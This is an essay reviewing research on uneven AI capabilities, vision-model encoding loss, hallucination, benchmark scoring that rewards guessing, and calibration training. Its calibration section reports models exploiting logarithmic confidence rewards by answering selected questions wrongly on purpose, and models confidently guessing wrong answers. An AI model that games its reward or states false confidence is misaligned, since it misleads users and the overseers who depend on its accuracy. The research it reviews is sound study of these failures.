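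The human figure is weak support for this. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks and, according to the fitted curve, only 80% of the four-minute ones. Some participants may have lacked the necessary skill and failed at once, while others could have managed very long tasks. A mixed group like that would produce the same curve even if nobody ever recovered from a mistake.

Some of the listed abilities have also improved without special data about human thinking. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot for their own errors in Tsui's test, and GPT-6 Astra almost completely solved the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Mineault and colleagues propose training models on eye movements, recordings of people thinking aloud and brain activity, with about 500 hours of data as a first milestone. They call it an open empirical question whether this would work. Until someone tries it, the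 main evidence for their explanation is a list of abilities that models were already known to lack.

### What happens to a picture before the model answers

Many models that answer questions about pictures have three parts. A vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, a connector converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, studied the connector in three open models. LLaVA passes on 576 lists per picture. Qwen2.5-VL merges every four into one, which leaves 144, and Idefics2 compresses them to 64.

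To see whether the connector preserved which pictures resemble each other, the researchers found the k pictures most similar to a given one before and after the conversion. They then calculated

overlap = (pictures on both lists) / k

The overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2 and only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers also trained another network to reconstruct the encoder's numbers from the connector's output. The model was more likely to answer wrongly where the reconstruction was poor. For example, LLaVA wrongly gave "18" as the fifth number in one photograph, and several patches that showed the answer were among the worst reconstructed.

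A low overlap doesn't always mean that useful detail has been lost. Of the three models, Qwen2.5-VL rearranged the information the most in its connector, but the result was more useful for finding other pictures of the same bird species. A correct match appeared among the five most similar pictures 11.7% of the time before the connector and 26.4% after it. That rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2.

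The language model itself can lose more of a picture's detail. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the numbers representing patches of the picture mix with those representing words as they pass through the model's layers, and often stop corresponding to a particular place in the picture. That could contribute to errors about position and direction.

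If the encoding loses a detail, reasoning about the encoded picture can't recover it. This fits the small benefit of extra effort on the Google exam's picture questions and the success of agents that ran their own code on the original image files. The eye-chart results don't fit, because Grok did much better when it reasoned for longer, and Claude did much worse when its instructions were shorter. The charts were the same, so the necessary detail must have reached the language model, which sometimes failed to use it. Poor encoding is therefore probably one of several causes of visual errors. The three models in Li and colleagues' study are also small and old, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

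### Why users may meet more errors than the average suggests

Whatever causes the gaps, a user has to decide whether to rely on a model that has them. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans works out what the gaps cost. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer drifts randomly along the line, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. The AI has the right answers at scattered known points and estimates the others by drawing a straight line between the nearest known point on each side. In a gap of length X, at a distance d from one end, the expected squared error is

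d(X − d) / X

The error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of the gap. It peaks at 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and at 2 in a gap of length 8. The average error over a gap of length X is X/6.

Gans uses an example in which gaps of 2 and 8 alternate, so the average gap is 5. But a user whose tasks are spread evenly along the line will be in a long gap 80% of the time, so the average gap around a task is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. A benchmark that gave every gap equal weight would show an average error of 5/6, or 0.83, while the user's average error would be 6.8/6, or 1.13. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points are scattered completely at random, the user's average error is twice the benchmark's.

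Gans sets the value of an answer at 1 − error/q, where q is the error at which the answer is no better than not using the AI. The more harmful a mistake is, the lower q is. The table applies these formulas with q = 1, first to the original gaps and then to an improved AI with twice as many known points.

| | Gaps of 2 and 8 | Gaps of 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error a user meets | 1.13 | 0.57 |
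| Value per task of using the AI for everything | −0.13 | 0.43 |
| Value per task of using it only where it helps | 0.24 | 0.43 |

With the original gaps, a user who can't tell good regions from bad should not use the AI at all, although the benchmark's figure of 0.83 makes it look worthwhile. A user who knows the expected error for every task can use the AI for the 43% of tasks that are in the short gaps or near the ends of the long ones, and gains 0.24 per task compared with not using it.

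With twice as many known points, using the AI for everything is worthwhile. Knowing its weak regions adds nothing, because even on the worst tasks the benefit now offsets the harm from mistakes. But the long gaps are still four times as long as the short ones. For someone whose mistakes are twice as harmful (q = 0.5), all the values would be the same as in the first column. Gans uses this to explain how surprising failures can persist in demanding work while average scores rise.

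A developer could also space the known points more evenly without adding any. If every gap were 5, the average error would be 0.83 and the AI would be worth using for everything.

The model is theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on its assumption that tasks are spread evenly. Real users may mostly ask about common subjects, which the training data also covers most, so they would meet fewer errors than the calculation suggests. In the 15 puzzle, someone who picked boards at random would almost never find the weak region. The calculation is more relevant to people with unusual tasks, such as researchers. They could learn from experience where an AI model is reliable, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways and reliability changes abruptly between them.

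### Why choosing problems may be especially hard to learn

Choosing a research problem meets none of Karpathy's three conditions. Nobody can rerun a field's history with a different choice, one attempt may take years, and experts disagree about how to grade it. Data are also scarce, because papers describe the problems researchers pursued but seldom the ones they dropped or why. On Gans's line, this region would have few known points, some of them disputed.

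These explanations suggest that models should do better when each decision is scored quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four of their tasks, the efficiency of two Claude models fell by about half, which roughly fits this prediction, though the drop could have been chance. But slow feedback is a problem for people too, and low agreement among experts suggests that they may not have learned this skill well either.

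### Will the weakness fade?

Judgement may simply improve as models do. On *TasteVal*, the best models' efficiency at planning experiments has recently doubled about every three months, which is good evidence of this for problems that come with a score. The evidence on choosing ideas is less encouraging. Zhong and colleagues found that models trained before 2026 matched more of that year's published ideas than newer models did, even though the newer ones might have seen the papers. The comparison covered only six models, which differed in many other ways, so it is weak evidence about the effect of scale, but it doesn't show steady progress.

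A model can improve on average and remain as uneven as before. For *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, researchers asked 30 model versions to propose as many distinct ideas as they could for each of 155 science questions. The versions with the highest averages also varied the most from question to question. But the number of ideas had no upper limit, so we should expect a wider range as the average rises, and the result doesn't show that stronger models are more uneven in proportion to their ability.

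Developers could also reward judgement directly. Tong and colleagues built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. An answer counted only if the model chose correctly when shown the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised Qwen3-30B's score from 69.7% to 82.7% on the main test, and from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than those in the training data. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. This suggests that general progress brings much of the same ability, although GPT-5.4's own training data may have shown which papers became famous.

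Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to teach another model to propose research ideas. The model writes several ideas for the same starting paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This gets around Karpathy's conditions, because the judge can grade thousands of ideas without waiting for anyone to carry them out. The trained model's ideas beat the untrained model's in comparisons of potential impact. But Si and colleagues' experiment showed that such ratings can change substantially once someone carries out the ideas.

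The reward is also only as reliable as the judge that assigns it. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) notes that reward models can cover open-ended tasks but are less reliable than automatic checks. Citations, like journal ranks, partly reflect what is fashionable in a field. In one published example, the judge correctly picks a paper on training methods partly because of its topic and "citation momentum". A model trained on this reward may become very good at proposing what a field already likes.

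Rewards of this kind will probably make models better at judgements that resemble past ones. They are less likely to teach models to recognise an important problem that most researchers overlook, because early citations would make it look unimportant. A harder test would use papers that their field ignored for years and later came to value, and give the judge only what was known when the papers appeared.

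## Explanations of confident guessing, and training that reduces it

Gaps in a model's knowledge explain why it can't answer some questions correctly, but not why it guesses instead of saying it doesn't know. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of a hallucination, defined as a plausible falsehood. The paper argues that pretraining makes some hallucinations unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing.

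### Why learning from text produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with a task that seems easier, telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are plausible false statements picked at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| plausible false statements, the model accepts a statement as valid when it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let e_test be the share of the test it gets wrong, and e_out the share of false statements in its own writing. Then

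e_out ≥ 2 × e_test − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, concerns the statements that the model accepts. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives them and their share of the training text.

A model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to false output. It may give a false statement a probability above 1/|E|, and so write it at least that often. Since each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, this mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output as to its error rate on the test. Or it may give a valid statement too little probability. If δ is small, most of the missing probability goes to false statements, because it can't go to statements the model already accepts, and there are too few valid statements among the rest to absorb it.

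Pretraining tends to keep δ small. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. If the total probability of the accepted statements were too high or too low, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training corrects the imbalance.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory gives an actual rate. Suppose a training text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of these statements concern people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the next birthday from the same source then has about a 20% chance of belonging to someone new. The model can't know that person's birthday, but it has learned that such texts give a date, so it writes one. If s is the share of training examples that appear only once, N the number of examples and |E| now the smallest number of wrong answers to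 any one question, then with at least 99% probability

e_out ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. With s at 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the model's error rate will be at least 19% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 90 percentage points, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to an error rate of s, so a much stronger bound is impossible in this setting.

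The proof assumes that each question has one right answer, which can be written only one way and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. A model would probably do worse if its training text contained errors or if answers could be phrased in several ways. But the proof also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training text. If users mostly ask about famous people, they will see fewer errors than the bound suggests.

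*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala in 2024, defines a fact as any statement that the source documents might contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version allows any division into valid and false statements, but it still assumes that everything in the training text is valid.

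Some common hallucinations have other causes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, notes that books and articles are usually mentioned many times, so few should be one-off facts. Models still often invent references, perhaps because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Letter-counting errors have a different cause. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which the model receives in pieces such as "D" and "EEP". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

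### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a birthday. Most tests don't reward this, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining earns 0, then answering with a chance p of being right earns an average of

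p − (1 − p) × L

With a penalty of 3, the 20% guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. Answering beats declining only when p is above L/(1 + L), which for a penalty of 3 is 75%. To set a threshold of t, an examiner therefore needs a penalty of t/(1 − t). (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above | Average score at 20% | At 60% | At 80% |
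|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Changing how answers are scored can reverse the ranking of real models. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They then repeated the test, telling the models that only right answers earn credit, so they should make their best guess. The last column shows the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

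| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test, which counts only correct answers, although it gave almost four times as many wrong ones. GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly. When told to guess, it got about 6 more questions in every 100 right and 56 more wrong, so only about 9% of its extra answers were right. Most of the questions it had declined were ones it would have got wrong, but declining them still lowered its score.

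Kalai and colleagues also checked ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but its guidelines suggest that an unhelpful reply should score below a fair answer with factual errors. So a developer who picks models by their benchmark scores will tend to pick models that guess. It is harder to say how much of today's guessing comes from that choice, because nobody has trained the same frontier model twice, once to do well under each kind of marking.

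### How later training spoils calibration

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed early on that a model can be well calibrated after pretraining and become less so later. The report plotted the probability that the model gave to answers on multiple-choice questions against how often those answers were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

A simple case shows why this can happen. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Pretraining favours a model that gives A a probability of 60%, because that minimises the logarithmic penalty. Suppose the model is then trained with a reward of 1 point for each right answer. It earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points if it keeps choosing A 60% of the time and B 40%, but 0.60 if it always chooses A. Training therefore pushes the probability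 of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The model becomes more accurate, but its probabilities no longer show which answers are doubtful.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument formally in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They slightly overstate it by claiming that the best strategy under such a reward always puts all the probability on a single response, since spreading it over several correct responses would earn just as much. Their experiment still supports the general point. As they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers, its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 88% to above 98%. Its calibration error, counting only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

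Stated confidence can also go wrong simply because a reward for correct answers ignores it, so nothing in the training corrects it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with this kind of reward on questions about short documents. The model reached 63% accuracy with an expected calibration error of 0.37, and its confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. These figures are consistent with a model that states nearly 100% confidence in every answer.

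The damage to calibration shows most clearly on tasks unlike those used in training. Damani and colleagues did one training run on documents and another on mathematics, and Wang and colleagues did one on mathematics with Qwen3-8B. In all three runs, calibration error fell on the kind of task used in training (from 0.53 to 0.37, 0.39 to 0.26 and 0.34 to 0.32), because accuracy rose towards the already high confidence. But calibration error increased on other tasks (from 0.40 to 0.46, 0.45 to 0.49 and 0.47 to 0.52), so a developer who checks calibration only on the training tasks could miss the problem.

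Training on people's preferences may add to confident guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after the training on sample answers and human feedback that follows pretraining. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, while calibration error rose by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points of calibration error. The comparison can't separate the effects of sample answers and feedback, but the researchers cite earlier work in which reward models favoured confident responses whether or not they were right. According to Lee, a 2026 study by Xie and colleagues attributes most of the overconfidence to reward training, and found that models trained only to imitate sample answers tend towards calibrated confidence.

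### Adding a reward for honest confidence

If the reward ignores stated confidence, an obvious remedy is to include it. Damani and colleagues have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and then pay it

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty for a single answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 20% confidence, a right answer earns 0.36 and a wrong one −0.04.

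One might worry that a model would answer wrongly on purpose and state 0% confidence, which incurs no Brier penalty at all. The first term prevents this. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model honestly states p, its average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and being honest about its chances.

Other plausible rewards fail this test. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier one, an answer that has a 20% chance of being right and is given with 20% confidence earns −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with near-zero confidence earns about 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models sometimes exploit such rewards on ordinary datasets by answering selected questions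 wrongly. The Brier reward also becomes exploitable if its penalty is weighted more heavily than the reward for a correct answer.

Tan and colleagues also show that the Brier reward is an average of scores under Kalai's error penalties. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold t at random after the model has stated its confidence. If the confidence is above t, the answer counts, and the model gains 1 point if right and loses t/(1 − t) if wrong. Otherwise it scores 0, as if it had declined to answer. If the examiner draws low thresholds more often than high ones, in proportion to 1 − t, the average score is exactly R, so training with the Brier reward prepares a model for every possible penalty at once.

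The table shows what happened in the three training runs when the researchers added the Brier term.

| Training run | Reward | Accuracy, similar tasks | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, Damani and colleagues | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, Damani and colleagues | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
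| | With Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, Wang and colleagues | Right answers only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.52 |
| | With Brier term | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 |

In every run, the Brier term greatly reduced calibration error and hardly changed accuracy on similar tasks. Calibration also improved on other tasks, but the error there was still large, at 0.21 to 0.31. On unfamiliar questions, Damani and colleagues' model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

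These models also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a number, which might have explained the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested the effects of the analysis and the reward separately on the document questions. Asking the ordinary model for this analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term reached 0.09 without any analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

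### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that the Brier term does reduce accuracy. When an overconfident model tends to be more confident in its right answers, training it to give right answers more often also raises its average confidence. Better calibration requires lowering that confidence, so the two goals require opposite changes to the same parameters. In their experiments on mathematics, the Brier reward produced noticeably lower accuracy than a reward for right answers only.

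Their alternative, DCPO, separately rewards the words of the solution for being correct and the words that state the confidence for being accurate. The confidence reward also uses the model's other attempts at the same question. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, 75% is a steadier target than the 1 or 0 from a single attempt. On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary reward training and reduced calibration error from the original model's 0.435 to 0.128.

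The later comparison by Wang and colleagues doesn't confirm the loss of accuracy. With the same starting model, the Brier reward gave 65.3% accuracy on mathematics, DCPO 64.7% and ordinary reward training 64.2%. On other tasks, DCPO's calibration error (0.32) was no better than the Brier reward's (0.31). The conflict that Ma and colleagues describe may be real but so small that other details of the training hide it.

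Wang and colleagues identify a different obstacle, which is that a model learns only from the confidence levels it tries. Before this training, small models rarely give a confidence below 50%. If a model almost never outputs 30%, training can't show that 30% would have earned a higher reward. The Brier reward then trains the model to shift between a few high values, which improves the average without separating easy questions from hard ones.

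They therefore add a preparatory stage, CalibSFT. The original model tries each question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence stated in each response with the average of the success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 attempts succeed, right responses get 70% confidence and wrong ones get 20%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. It learns the confidence from all of them but the reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't practise mistakes.

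With this preparation, the Brier reward produced a calibration error of 0.09 on mathematics and 0.18 on other tasks. Accuracy rose slightly, to 67.2% and 45.7% respectively. Four other confidence rewards, including DCPO, also gave better calibration after the same preparation. The method worked in these experiments, but they all used small open models, so they don't show how it would affect a frontier model.

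The models in these experiments always gave an answer, so their stated confidence leads to abstention only if someone uses it to withhold answers. A hospital could withhold every answer with confidence below 90%, while a quiz app could show them all. Without such a cut-off, good calibration doesn't prevent hallucination. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

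### Models that can decline or look things up

The statistical bound applies only to models that reproduce the patterns of their training text, so it doesn't prove that all language models must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain.

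This seems to conflict with the bound, which implies that a model free of errors must be badly calibrated. The bound measures calibration by δ, which compares what the model writes with what the training text contains. A model that declines to guess unknown birthdays no longer writes like its training text, so δ is large, but its stated confidence can still be perfectly accurate. The Brier reward improves the accuracy of stated confidence, which the bound does not limit.

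Search helps in a different way, by giving the model facts it didn't learn. But when a search fails, a guess still scores better than "I don't know" under ordinary marking. Search also doesn't help a model that miscounts letters. Tools like search therefore leave fewer questions on which a model has to guess or decline, but they don't change which of the two scores better.

### Would different marking change what developers train for?

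Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce hallucinations, they had each model answer twice, compare its answers, and decline if they disagreed. With the ordinary questions, this cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also its right ones from 71% to 61%. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the method.

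When the question stated the penalty, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. The improvement at a penalty of zero came partly from a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and didn't decline, so the results at the other penalties are more informative. Stating the rules wasn't enough on its own. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by declining every question.

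A developer could also train a model to be careful only when a question mentions a penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a model that does well on a test that states the penalty might not be as careful in ordinary use. A test with a hidden but sensible penalty would be closer to ordinary use, although people would disagree about what the penalty should be.

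Whether developers would respond to a change in how benchmarks are marked depends on which scores they care about. Some tests already penalise errors, and on one of them, AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than its GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can evidently reduce guessing even while most benchmarks still reward it. Benchmark marking therefore seems less likely to be the only cause of confident guessing, though changing it would remove one reason to keep models guessing.

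### Would users accept more "I don't know"?

A model that declines to answer more often may be more reliable and still lose customers. GPT-5-mini declined almost two thirds of the SimpleQA questions. Ordinary users would see it decline much less often, because SimpleQA consists largely of obscure facts, but some would probably prefer a competitor that always answers. If people also rate confident responses more highly, training on their preferences will counteract any reward for caution. None of these experiments measured which model people would choose after using both for a while.

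Instead of making a precise guess or refusing to answer, a model can leave out a detail, ask a question or give a vaguer answer that it has better grounds for. Kalai and colleagues mention "Sometime in autumn" as an alternative to an invented date. That answer would have been right for Kalai's own birthday, but most benchmarks would still mark it wrong.
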